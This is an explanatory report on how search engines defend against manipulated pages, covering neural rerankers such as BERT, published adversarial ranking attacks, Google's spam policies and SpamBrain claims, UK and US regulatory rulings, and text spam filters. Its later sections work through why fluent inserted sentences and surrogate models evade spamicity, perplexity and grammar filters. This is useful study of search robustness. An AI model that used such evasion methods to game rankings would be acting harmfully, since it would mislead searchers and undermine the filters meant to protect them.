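# Search engines' defences against manipulated text, and why fluent, consistent insertions can evade them

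## How neural search ranks pages and what counts as manipulation

A search engine answers a query with a ranked list of pages, and most people look only at the top of it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, that traffic and clicks drop markedly further down the list. Site owners therefore have good reason to change their pages so that they rank higher. Changing pages for this purpose is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Some SEO makes pages better, but "black-hat" SEO uses methods that the search engine forbids. Search companies respond with anti-SEO defences, which are rules, filters, penalties and ranking methods meant to stop manipulated pages from gaining rank.

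Keyword stuffing, the classic form of manipulation, is the repetition of a query or its words in a page. A program that counts words can usually catch it. Many search systems now also use neural ranking models, neural networks that score how relevant a text is to a query. A few well-chosen words can mislead these models, and those words are hard for a filter to detect if they also read naturally and suit the text around them.

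### One query in two stages

Running a large neural network over every page in the index for every query would take far too much computation, so a fast method first picks out candidates, and a slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then orders them. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common technique in real-world systems.

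The usual cheap method is BM25, a formula that treats a page as a bag of words and ignores their order. For a query $q$ and a page $d$ it adds up one term for each query word $t$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the page, $|d|$ is the page's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants set by the engineer. IDF is larger for rare words, so *passport* counts for much more than *take*. The fraction grows more slowly as a word repeats. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a page of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give about 1.4, ten give about 2.0, and no number of repeats gives more than 2.2. BM25 therefore mildly discourages keyword stuffing, though each repeat still adds a little to the score.

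The passage "The passport office issues replacement booklets within three weeks" answers the question but shares only one word with the query, so BM25 may well place it below a passage that mentions passport renewal but gives no time. The reranker can correct this. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) took the 1,000 passages that BM25 ranked highest for each query and rescored them with BERT, a language model from Google. They joined the query to each passage as a single input of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), trained the model to output the probability that the passage is relevant, and sorted the passages by that probability. Because the model processes the query and passage together, it can connect "three weeks" with "how long".

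A reranker can only reorder the pages it receives from the first stage. Nogueira and Cho note that BM25 may miss some relevant passages, and the reranker cannot recover them. Unless the engine also uses a neural model for the first stage, as some do, a manipulated page must therefore score well enough on query words to reach the reranker. Most attack experiments on rerankers start with pages already on the candidate list.

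### What matching on meaning changes

Much of the benefit of neural ranking probably comes from matching searches to pages that use different words for the same thing. Craswell and colleagues compared runs by NDCG@10, a measure that rewards highly relevant results near the top. The best run with a pre-trained language model beat the best traditional run by 29.4% on whole documents and by 37.4% on short passages. They suggest that the gap may be wider for passages because a short text is less likely to contain the searcher's exact words. It may also be wider because some teams had already practised on a public leaderboard for the passage task.

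BERT relies less than BM25 on repeated query words, so it should be harder to manipulate by repeating them. In *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019), BM25's matches depended more on query-word frequency than BERT's did in about 96% of queries. But exact matches still seem to matter a good deal, according to earlier work reviewed in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022).

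In laboratory tests, crude tricks remain more effective than one might expect. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, put the query at the start of random passages unrelated to it. With one copy of the query, the passage reached the top five of 100 in 8.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the reranker. With three copies, the range was 42% to 61%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, replaced a run of words in each text with query terms, which raised the text's rank in 93.1% of cases for documents and 99.5% for passages.

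Keyword stuffing is conspicuous. Wu and colleagues asked three people to mark documents as altered or unaltered, and they marked 88% of the originals and 6% of the stuffed documents as unaltered. Filters also catch stuffing easily by computing a page's spamicity, a score for how much its use of terms looks designed to raise its ranking. The claim that neural search has weakened keyword tricks is therefore best read as a claim about rankers and filters together.

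Neural ranking also has a weakness that BM25 lacks. Under BM25, anyone can calculate an added word's effect by hand. A query word raises the score by a known amount, and any other word only makes the page slightly longer. In a neural reranker, every word affects how the network represents every other word, so a word absent from the query can raise the score, and nobody can list in advance which words will do so.

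In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) inserted or swapped in a single word, chosen for its closeness to the overall meaning of the query. When they used the model's internals to pick the position, the page rose in 59% to 91% of cases, by an average of 8 to 13 places in a list of 100. Two simple rules that didn't need the internals raised the page in 31% to 57% of cases, by an average of 2 to 9 places. These gains are modest, and the pages easiest to move ranked roughly 40 to 80, so one word will not usually bring a page into the top results. Since the word is often a query word or close to one, the method is partly a small-scale form of keyword stuffing, but a filter that looks for repetition would find almost no sign of it.

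### Manipulation and legitimate optimisation

Wu and colleagues define web spamming as changes to pages "intended to mislead search engines into ranking some pages higher than they deserve". By this definition, a change counts as manipulation if someone made it to raise the page's rank rather than to inform readers. This seems right, though limited, and it is hard to apply.

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, white-hat SEO changes a page in good faith and within the search engine's rules and expectations, while black-hat SEO exploits loopholes. Good faith can't be read from the text, because an editor who adds the phrase *passport renewal* to a page about replacement booklets to help searchers find it produces the same page as a marketer who adds it only to raise the page's rank. The search engine sets the rules and in practice decides what a page "deserves", so a site owner who disagrees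 has no outside standard to appeal to. Even specialists use the term SEO loosely. Shortly after presenting white-hat SEO as legitimate, the survey describes SEO in general as the creation of pages with no real informational value.

Tamber and Lin separate attacks that lift a low-ranked but possibly relevant page from attacks that promote content unrelated to the query. Someone who searches for information about passports and gets an advertisement for pills is clearly worse off. But moving an on-topic page up ten places may do no harm, and could even correct a ranking mistake. Many attack experiments count both outcomes as successes.

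Spammers can alter more than text. Link schemes build links between pages to make some of them look important, and cloaking shows the search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors get. These tactics need different defences. The experiments on neural rankers concern words, mostly in the body of a page, though search engines also use the page's title, its address and the descriptive tags in its header.

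### What an attacker may know

Wu and colleagues state the attacker's task as a search for a change $p$ to a document $d$ such that

$$\text{Rank}(q, d+p) < \text{Rank}(q, d)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(d, d+p)\ge\epsilon$$

A smaller rank means a higher position, Sim measures how close the new text is in meaning to the original, and $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity allowed. Without the second condition, the attacker could paste in the query. Some attacks also require the new text to be fluent, often using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

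The difficulty of manipulating a ranking depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate how sensitive the score is to each word, which shows where a change will have the most effect. With score-based access, the model is hidden but its relevance scores are visible, so the attacker can try a change and see whether the score rises, even if the page's rank stays the same. With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the order of the results. This is the hardest case and the most realistic, since public search engines show a list of results without scores.

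An attacker who sees only ranked lists can still build a surrogate model by sending the search engine many queries, recording the rankings and training a private copy on them. The attacker can inspect the copy's internals, so they use it to work out what to change in a page and hope that the change also works on the real ranker. Wu and colleagues used this method, as did Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) in *Order-Disorder*, which introduced the PAT attack. The attack is probably easier in the laboratory than against a live engine, because the researchers could use lists of 100 or 1,000 results, while live engines usually show only the top part of the list, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

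Comparisons of results from different settings need a warning. Karmakar and colleagues, for example, lacked the computing power to run the attack from *PRADA* in its original form, so they gave it full access to the model. Their figures for it therefore do not measure what an outsider could do.

### The test collections

Most of these experiments use MS MARCO or the TREC Deep Learning collections, which share much of their text. Microsoft's MS MARCO takes its questions from anonymised Bing queries, according to *MS MARCO* (2016). For each query, human editors saw Bing's ten top-ranked passages, wrote an answer, and marked the passage they had used. The ranking version has about 8.8 million passages and a development set of 6,980 queries. A companion collection holds 3.2 million whole documents.

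Most queries have only one passage labelled relevant, and an unlabelled passage may be a good answer that no editor used. Wu and colleagues reason that they are unlikely to promote a relevant document by accident because each query has only one, but there may be others that were never labelled. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) describes another weakness, which is that every passage is in the collection because Bing returned it for one of the dataset's own queries, possibly a test query, whereas a real search engine's collection can't be built from future queries.

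The TREC Deep Learning track is a yearly evaluation in which research groups rank the same texts, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology then has assessors judge the results. Passages get a grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The 2019 passage test has only 43 queries but 9,260 judgments, about 215 per query. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports 54 queries for the 2020 edition. Both editions gave rerankers 1,000 candidate passages. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) shows that the number was 100 by 2023.

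Neither collection fully represents web search. The TREC document set, for instance, gives each page's address, title and body text, but nothing about the site's history or which pages link to it. A trigger (a short piece of text that an attacker inserts to raise a page's score) that works in these tests has therefore worked against a reranker that uses only text, and a live engine may also use other signals.

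### Measures and kinds of evidence

The attack success rate is the share of manipulated texts that rise in rank at all. It counts a passage that moves from 98th to 97th the same as one that moves from 98th to 3rd, so an attack can have a 90% success rate and very little practical effect. The average number of ranks gained is more informative if the length of the list is known, since a gain of 50 places is far more significant among 100 candidates than among 1,000. The share of texts that reach the top 100 uses a fixed threshold, but that threshold is low for a list of 1,000, since few searchers read to the hundredth result.

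MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank within the first ten results, measures the ranker itself. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or 0 if none of the first ten results is relevant, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. If the first relevant result is at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, and a third query has none in its first ten, the scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the mean is 1.25 / 3, or about 0.417. Papers often multiply the mean by 100, which gives 41.7 here. On the MS MARCO development set, Nogueira and Cho report 16.7 for BM25 and 36.5 for their larger BERT reranker.

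Tests of defences report mean reciprocal rank (MRR) because a defence that blocks triggers but lowers MRR makes ordinary searches worse. However, MRR is a poor way to detect attacks, because it does not change if a manipulated page climbs to rank 2 while the right answer stays at rank 1.

The evidence on defences comes in several forms, and each shows something different. Disclosures by search companies are the main public source on what runs in production, but outsiders can rarely check them. A filter test on labelled pages measures how often the filter catches spam and how often it flags honest pages, but only for the kinds of spam in that sample. An attack experiment proves that a particular ranker has a weakness, but not that a live engine shares it or that anyone exploits it. Detector benchmarks compare detectors on the same texts, and the scores depend heavily on whether the attacks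 in the test resemble those in the training data. A mathematical guarantee, or certified robustness, covers every possible change within a stated limit, such as a number of substituted words, but no change beyond it. Observation of live search comes closest to what users see, because every defence is running at once, but the observer cannot tell which defence was effective and never sees the pages that the engine removed.

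## What search companies disclose about their defences

Google handles more than 90% of searches in the UK, according to Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (2026), and most of the public evidence about working anti-SEO defences concerns Google. Google's policies list the practices it may punish, but a rule against a practice doesn't show that Google can detect it. In its yearly spam reports, Google claims large improvements but doesn't describe its methods. Court records are more reliable because an opponent could challenge them, but they come from a monopoly case and contain little about how spam detection works.

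### What Google forbids

Google defines spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems" so that content appears prominently. It looks for violations of its spam policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that violate the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results, and Google reserves the right to act against practices the policies don't list.

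Google's examples of keyword stuffing are lists of phone numbers, blocks of city names, and a phrase repeated until it sounds unnatural, all of which a reader would notice. A single well-written sentence that someone adds to an honest page to raise its score looks nothing like these examples, but it still breaks Google's general rule against manipulating rankings. To apply the rule to such a sentence, Google has to judge the writer's intent from the text.

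Google does not treat AI-generated text as spam in itself, but producing it primarily to manipulate rankings breaks the rules, as Sullivan and Nelson (2023) explained on behalf of its search quality team. Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" covers producing many pages that offer users little or nothing, whether with AI or by other means, so it does not apply to a single added sentence. Because Google permits AI writing, detecting it would not be enough to show whether a page breaks the rules.

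Google's policies on hacked content and user-generated spam are more relevant because both can involve text inserted into otherwise normal pages. Hacked content includes text that an intruder adds to someone else's page, and Google warns that hackers may "subtly manipulate existing pages". User-generated spam includes promotional posts that users add to forums and comment sections, often without the site owner's knowledge. But Google's examples of injected content rely on hidden links, hidden text or cloaking. A visible sentence in a sensible place does not leave the traces that these techniques leave in the page's code or in the difference between what the crawler and the visitor receive.

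Google also forbids automated queries, including scraping results to check rankings, without its permission. The surrogate models used in neural attacks depend on such queries, so strict enforcement would hamper attackers before they change any pages. It would also hinder researchers who want to test Google's defences from outside.

On 15 May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers to its definition of spam, covering AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that answer a search with generated text. Google called this a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) notes that it introduced no new rules. The change makes clear that a site owner who writes a passage to get a brand into an AI answer risks the same treatment as one who writes it to rank higher in ordinary results. Google changed only its documentation, so the update is not evidence that it has become better at detecting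 such passages. Existing filters may also need adapting for AI answers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority observes in its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* that ranking inside AI features may be technically distinct from the ranking of other results.

### What Google claims for SpamBrain

SpamBrain is Google's AI-based spam-prevention system, launched in 2018. Google reports its performance mostly as multiples of earlier results. Google (2022) said that SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. A year later, Google (2023) said that it detected five times as many in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as at launch. These figures imply that detections in 2020 were about seven times the launch level and then rose roughly thirtyfold in two years. Some of that rise probably reflects better detection, but some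 may reflect more spam or a broader definition of a spam site. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because Google gives no starting number and no estimate of the total amount of spam.

The best-known claim is that Google Search is more than 99% free of spam. Google made this claim about searches for 2021 and about visits from Search for 2022. Neither report explains how Google measured this. If Google counts only the spam that its own systems or reviewers recognise, manipulated text that fools them counts towards the spam-free share.

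The reports also give figures for particular kinds of spam. According to Google, SpamBrain reduced hacked spam by 70% and gibberish on hosting platforms by 75% in 2021. In 2022, its detection of hacked sites rose tenfold, and it detected 50 times as many link-spam sites as at the previous link spam update. Only the gibberish figure concerns how a page is written, and fluent insertions are by definition not gibberish. Neither report gives the share of spam that SpamBrain misses or the number of honest pages it flags, both of which are needed to judge a filter.

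### Where Google can stop a page

The earliest point at which Google can reject a page is when its crawler, the program that fetches pages from the web, visits it. Google says that SpamBrain can recognise spam on the first visit and keep the page out of the index. Google's Gary Illyes said the company filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which took the figure from another site's recap of a Google event. This defence should work against throwaway pages, but it seems poorly suited to catching a sentence added later to an established page, because Google has already indexed that page. Google may well check pages again when it revisits them, but its description of this defence mentions only the first visit.

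Pages that get into the index can still lose rank automatically. Google seems to judge whole sites as well as pages. It counts spam sites in its reports, and it tells owners whose sites fell after a spam update that their sites may recover if its systems "learn over a period of months" that the sites comply. A judgement based on months of a site's behaviour is more likely to catch someone who puts triggers in hundreds of pages than someone who edits a single page.

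Automatic demotion could catch that one edit only if it had a signal that the sentence doesn't belong on the page. Google's closest description of such a signal is its remark that stuffed keywords often appear "out of context". An insertion that suits the surrounding text also avoids that problem. Google may have better checks that it hasn't disclosed.

Google has also used ranking changes against pages that stay just within its rules. In 2021, many pages that ranked for product-review searches merely reworded the manufacturer's description. Google says it made two substantial changes to how it evaluates reviews, which promoted pages with better content and expertise. This kind of defence doesn't need to identify manipulation. For example, if the ranker gives enough weight to first-hand testing, a page that shows no such testing gains less from a clever sentence. The approach is less useful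 against a trigger on a page that is already good.

The next layer is the manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer imposes. Google (2024) explains that the site's owner receives a notice through Search Console, its service for site owners, and can ask Google to reconsider the penalty. Unlike a simple filter, a reviewer can weigh context and motive, and might notice, for instance, that the same odd sentence appears on dozens of pages under one owner. But Google must first have some reason to send a reviewer to the page, and a fluent insertion gives it little reason to do so.

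Some signals, mainly links, come from outside the text, so good writing does not help a page evade them. Google still uses links to discover and rank pages, and in December 2022 it released an update that used SpamBrain to detect and neutralise unnatural ones (Google, 2022). It had trained the system to find sites that build spammy links and sites that exist to pass them on. When Google cancels the benefit of such links, a site cannot regain it by cleaning up. These measures do not detect inserted sentences, but they may limit their effect, since a page with a high text score and no genuine links may still rank below established competitors.

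A site's reputation can help or hinder an attacker. Google generally presumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so the same trigger is probably more effective on a respected site than on a new one. Google's site reputation policy is meant to limit one way of exploiting this presumption, where a site publishes third-party content mainly so that the content benefits from the site's standing. A typical case is a casino advertisement on a medical site. Reviewers consider whether the page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who appears to have written it, and whether copies exist elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A sentence inside one of the host's own articles would probably pass all of these checks.

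This policy now varies by region. Montti (2026), in *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*, reported that Google was ending these penalties in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The change took effect on 30 August 2026. It followed a European Commission investigation into whether the policy unfairly demoted publishers that carry content from commercial partners, according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. For users in the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host and rank it on its own merits. The casino page can therefore carry a manual penalty in searches from London but not from Paris. Google emailed affected site owners about the change roughly two months after it took effect, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications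 For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026).

### Spam updates in 2026

Google's automated spam detection runs all the time, and the company calls a notable improvement to it a "spam update". The Search Status Dashboard, where Google logs changes to ranking, lists three spam updates in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026.

| Start of update in 2026 | Time to roll out |
|---|---|
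| 24 March | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| 24 June | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September | 13 days, 16 hours |

By 11 November the dashboard listed no further spam updates. Its newest entry was a core update, a broader change to how results are ranked, which had begun the day before.

Google discloses very little about what its updates change. Its August notice stated that the update applied to all languages worldwide and that the rollout might take a few days. Google published no list of targets, blog post or new policies with it (PPC Land, 2026). Google described the September update as normal, although it took about two weeks and the previous three had each taken less than three days. Google would not tell Search Engine Roundtable (2026) what share of searches the September update affected. Rankings moved noticeably during the rollout, but finding out how much spam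 disappeared would require observing live results.

The recap of the Google event offers some explanation for the faster pace. It reports Google staff saying that much more new content was appearing, that a high percentage of content was spam, and that the spam team now used AI to help catch it. They also said that Google builds new spam filters from user feedback, and Illyes warned that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. This account is second-hand at best. If it's accurate, Google's effort is going mostly into large volumes of poor pages that users notice and complain about. Few people would complain about a useful page with one sentence added to raise its ranking.

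### Evidence from court, patents and a leak

More detail has come out through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). One remedy requires Google to share data from its search index with qualified competitors.

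Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* includes a passage from the case that lists some of the data at issue, such as the time Google first saw each document's address, the time of the last crawl, a device-type flag and a spam score. In its appeal, Google wrote that it marks up crawled pages with signals that identify spam and duplicates. Search Engine Roundtable also published SEO consultant Marie Haynes's notes on the judge's 2025 opinion. In her reading, Google uses the spam score, along with quality and popularity signals, to decide what to crawl.

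This is evidence that Google keeps a spam score for individual documents as well as judging whole sites, and it is much better evidence than a spam report. A document-level score could in principle respond to one inserted sentence, but a score built only from links and signs of hacking would miss it. These passages don't reveal what goes into the score.

A trial exhibit that the US Department of Justice has published describes DeepRank, a Google ranking model based on BERT, the language model behind the reranker that Nogueira and Cho tested. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output down into signals resembling its traditional ones, and that a combination of the two gave better results. A weakness in BERT-style rankers is therefore relevant to Google, but the neural signal is one of several, so a trigger that changes it a lot may change the final ranking much less. According to the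 same exhibit, Google avoids a system that simply predicts clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

According to another exhibit from the US Department of Justice, it can be hard to know where to intervene when a ranking function goes wrong, and deep learning "has made that even worse". The comment is about ranking faults in general, but it probably applies to triggers as well, because an engineer who learns that a certain phrase inflates scores can block the phrase without fixing the underlying fault.

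Google's patents on gibberish detection and its interface documentation, leaked in 2024, are weaker evidence because they don't show which methods or values Google uses to rank pages today. A patent shows only that the company thought a method worth protecting, and a field name in the leaked documentation shows only that its software can store a value.

### The dispute over secrecy

One of Google's objections to sharing the index data is that spammers could use it to reverse engineer some of its algorithms. The concern is reasonable, because someone who could look up a page's spam score would have something close to score-based access to the filter. However, under the judgment, only approved competitors get the data, so a spammer would first need a leak or a cooperative competitor. The plaintiffs argued in a brief published by the US Department of Justice that sharing index data carried no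 undue risk of reverse engineering.

Secrecy about signals may also protect less than it seems. One argument in the exhibit on DeepRank is that a competitor could come close to Google's system without its ranking signals. According to the exhibit on repairs, clicks, addresses and queries would be enough to work out the main components of the final score. This is the reasoning behind surrogate models, but a spammer who sees only the top results would have far less to learn from than a competitor with that data.

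The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide how much Google may keep secret, after businesses complained that Google ranked pages unfairly and changed its systems without enough warning. On 17 June 2026, the CMA issued its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, which obliges Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for unpaid results, including those within AI answers. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply.

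The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to publish sufficient information about how it ranks results and to announce important changes in advance. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, and at least 15 of a significant change that it can explain but that publishers can't act on directly. The CMA considers that the introduction of the site reputation policy would probably have fallen under the 30-day rule and the introduction of BERT under the 15-day rule. Google had argued for limits on delay, partly because a slow rollout leaves users exposed to harmful spam for longer.

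Google also asked for two exemptions from disclosure, one for proxy signals (the measurable stand-ins that feed into ranking scores) and one for information that could help people manipulate results. The CMA accepted the substance of both. Google must explain the aim of a change to its key ranking criteria, but it can withhold the proxy signals and anything that could lead to manipulation. It may also withhold commercially harmful information, but it must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. As worded, that duty seems to apply only to the commercial exemption, so the CMA may not automatically learn what Google has withheld on anti-spam grounds, although it can still demand evidence under its formal powers.

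The order does more for people who think Google has penalised them wrongly, provided a human imposed the penalty. The CMA expects Google to give a substantive answer to a reconsideration request within 14 business days, and publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index can use a separate dispute process. If SpamBrain automatically demotes an honest page, its owner gets neither. The owner can comment on a recent change to the system, and Google must report to the CMA if at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days. But this channel is for reporting harm to a market, and a complaint solely about one publisher's position relative to another's doesn't qualify.

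Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association told Press Gazette she was disappointed that the CMA would judge Google's compliance by its processes rather than by ranking outcomes. She argued that a change that looks neutral on paper can still lower the ranking of trusted editorial content. Google replied that its ranking systems were already fair and transparent, and that it was committed to protecting their integrity.

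The case for secrecy is strong for a spam filter's signals and thresholds, because an attacker could write around them, but it is much weaker for error rates. A breakdown of misses by technique might show spammers which techniques work. But they would learn very little from the overall share of honest pages that SpamBrain demotes by mistake, while site owners and researchers would learn a lot. The CMA's order does not specifically require Google to publish that figure.

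## How text-based spam filters work and how they were first tested

Researchers have described their own spam filters in much more detail than Google has. Each filter scores a text and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tested four kinds of filter on short passages from MS MARCO. They set the first three thresholds below to maximise accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of original and manipulated passages. The fourth filter is a classifier trained on examples of both, and it flags any text it rates as more likely manipulated than not.

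| Filter | Range of scores | Flags a text if the score is | Original texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamicity | 0 to 1 | above 0.16 | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 1 upwards | above 44.0 | 26.5% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0 to 1 | below 0.67 | 26.2% |
| Trained classifier | 0 to 1 | above 0.5 | 1.6% |

At these settings, the first three filters flag more than a quarter of honest passages. The even split between honest and manipulated passages partly explains this, because it gives a false alarm no more weight than a missed attack. A search engine, where most pages are honest, would need stricter thresholds and so would miss more manipulation. The classifier's low false-alarm rate comes from a test on the same kinds of attack it was trained on.

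### Term spamicity

Term spamicity compares a page with the most heavily stuffed page possible with the same keywords. *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (Zhou, Pei and Tang, 2008) introduced it for programs such as web browsers, which have neither a copy of the web nor labelled spam to learn from.

The filter first extracts the page's keywords, leaving out very common words such as *the*. For each keyword $t$ it calculates the term frequency, TF, which is the keyword's share of all keyword occurrences on the page. It multiplies this by IDF, here the total number of documents on the web divided by the number that contain the word. Zhou and colleagues estimated these numbers by sending each keyword to a search engine. The spamicity of page $p$ is the sum of these products divided by the largest sum the page could reach:

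$$\text{spamicity}(p)=\frac{\sum_{t\in Q}\text{TF}(t)\times\text{IDF}(t)}{\text{TFIDF}_{\max}(p)}$$

$Q$ is the set of the page's own keywords, so the filter doesn't require the query the author had in mind. If the page has $l$ keyword occurrences and $n$ different keywords, it reaches the maximum when every keyword occurs once except the rarest, which occurs $l-n+1$ times.

Suppose a page about renewing passports has 40 keyword occurrences and 21 different keywords. *Passport* has an IDF of 100, *renewal* has 200, and the other 19 words have 20 each. An honest version uses *passport* three times, *renewal* twice and the other words 35 times in all. Since the division by 40 cancels out, plain counts are enough:

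$$\frac{3(100)+2(200)+35(20)}{20(200)+1(100)+19(20)}=\frac{1{,}400}{4{,}480}\approx 0.31$$

If the owner replaces 15 of the ordinary words so that *passport renewal* appears ten times, the top line becomes 3,400 and the spamicity rises to 0.76. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with a threshold of 0.65, so their filter would flag this page as spam.

Suppose the owner instead adds only one sentence to the honest page, containing the keywords *passport*, *renewal* and six words the page already uses. Spamicity falls slightly, to 0.30, because the longer page could have held far more stuffing than it does. If the six words are new to the page and equally common, spamicity rises to 0.36. The filter detects nothing unusual in either case, though the added sentence may have changed a neural ranker's score a good deal.

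The formula has other weaknesses. Unlike most ranking formulas, it does not take the logarithm of IDF, so very rare words can dominate the score. If the stuffed page above also contained one surname with an IDF of 10,000, its spamicity would drop from 0.76 to 0.07. A text that repeats no keyword scores exactly 1, because it cannot be stuffed any further without losing a word. That score is right for a bare list of search terms, which is meant to make a page match many queries. Zhou and Pei (2009) describe this strategy in *OSD*, along with a second one, repeating a few chosen words. But an honest passage of two or three sentences may also repeat few keywords, and so score high.

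Partly for these reasons, a threshold from one study is of little use in another. The best threshold was 0.65 for the 2006 web pages that Zhou and colleagues tested and 0.16 for the passages that Chen and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.08 on whole documents. Differences in text length and IDF estimates probably account for much of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged a problem with their assumption that searchers are equally likely to use any keyword. They built a second version that combines six signs of spam: repetition in the body, title, header tags and text of incoming links, the share of invisible keywords, and the share of the page's address made up of keywords. This version was more accurate than the first, with a best threshold of 0.76. The later attack experiments by Wu and colleagues and the tests by Chen and colleagues use the first version,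 so an attack that gets past "the spamicity filter" in those papers has evaded the less accurate version.

### Perplexity and dilution

Stuffed text usually reads badly as well, and perplexity is a way to measure this. A language model works through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it. The less likely the token, the larger $-\log p$, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the average over all $n$ tokens:

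$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. Chen and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and discarded passages above the threshold.

The idea is older than neural language models. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, counted word sequences in a large crawl and used the counts to estimate how likely each word was after the words before it. Random strings of dictionary words scored as improbable, as they had hoped. But spam was also more common than usual among the most predictable pages, probably because some spam repeats itself. A filter that flags only high-perplexity (improbable) text would miss those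 pages, as well as fluent text written by a language model, which is likely to be at least as predictable as ordinary human writing.

A more basic problem is that perplexity is an average, so normal text dilutes a short insertion. Take a passage of 60 tokens that averages 3.0 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of $e^{3.0}\approx 20$. Someone adds six odd tokens at 6.0 nats each. Alone, they would have a perplexity of 403. Together with the passage they give

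$$\exp\left(\frac{60\times 3.0+6\times 6.0}{66}\right)=\exp(3.27)\approx 26$$

which is well below the threshold of 44 in the table. Six smoother tokens at 4.0 nats each raise the perplexity only to 22. On a page of 1,200 tokens, even the odd ones would move it from 20.1 to just 20.4. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the insertion doesn't make the words after it harder to predict. In practice it may do so a little.)

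The obvious remedy is to score short windows of, say, six tokens and flag a page if any window is too surprising. The six odd tokens would then stand out with a score of 403 if a window lined up with them. The smoother tokens would score 55, which is less clearly abnormal.

Averages over short windows vary a lot. Suppose tokens in honest text average 3.0 nats with a standard deviation of 2.5, and treat them as independent and roughly normal. The average of a six-token window then has a standard deviation of about $2.5/\sqrt{6}\approx 1.0$. About one honest window in six would average more than 4.0 nats, so a threshold low enough to catch the smoother trigger would flag nearly every page. Even at a threshold of 6.0 nats, which only about one honest window in 600 exceeds, an honest page of 1,200 tokens has 200 non-overlapping windows and so about a 28% chance of being flagged.

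Real pages would probably cause more false alarms than this calculation suggests, because surprising tokens come in clusters. A surname, a street address, a part number, a drug name or a list of ingredients can each fill a whole window with tokens that a language model predicts poorly. Pages with many such details are often the ones searchers want. A filter could reduce these false alarms by considering the rest of the page, since a name that has already appeared several times is easier to predict. It could also use the window score only to select pages for a slower check. Neither change would help much against a trigger whose words are no more surprising than the sentences around it, and attacks such as PAT search for roughly this kind of trigger.

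### Grammar and acceptability

Unusual facts and broken sentences both raise perplexity in much the same way, so a filter that checked only grammar might raise fewer false alarms over names and technical terms. Ntoulas and colleagues wanted to check whether pages were grammatical and, ultimately, whether they made sense, but the language-processing methods of 2006 needed too much computing power, so they counted word sequences instead.

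Neural classifiers have since made such checks practical. Chen and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a dataset for judging whether text is grammatical. The model takes the text of a passage, without a query, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The filter discards any passage that scores too low. It needs no examples of spam, so it doesn't depend on having seen a particular attack before. In their tests, it handled attacks that were new to it better than the other filters did, though it did much worse against an attack that inserts complete sentences.

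The filter has that weakness because it measures grammar. It can catch a string of query words, or a synonym that doesn't fit its sentence, because these attacks damage the language. It can't catch an attack that leaves the language intact. For example, "Our office also helps with urgent passport renewal" is a good English sentence whether or not it belongs on the page, and whatever reason the author had for adding it.

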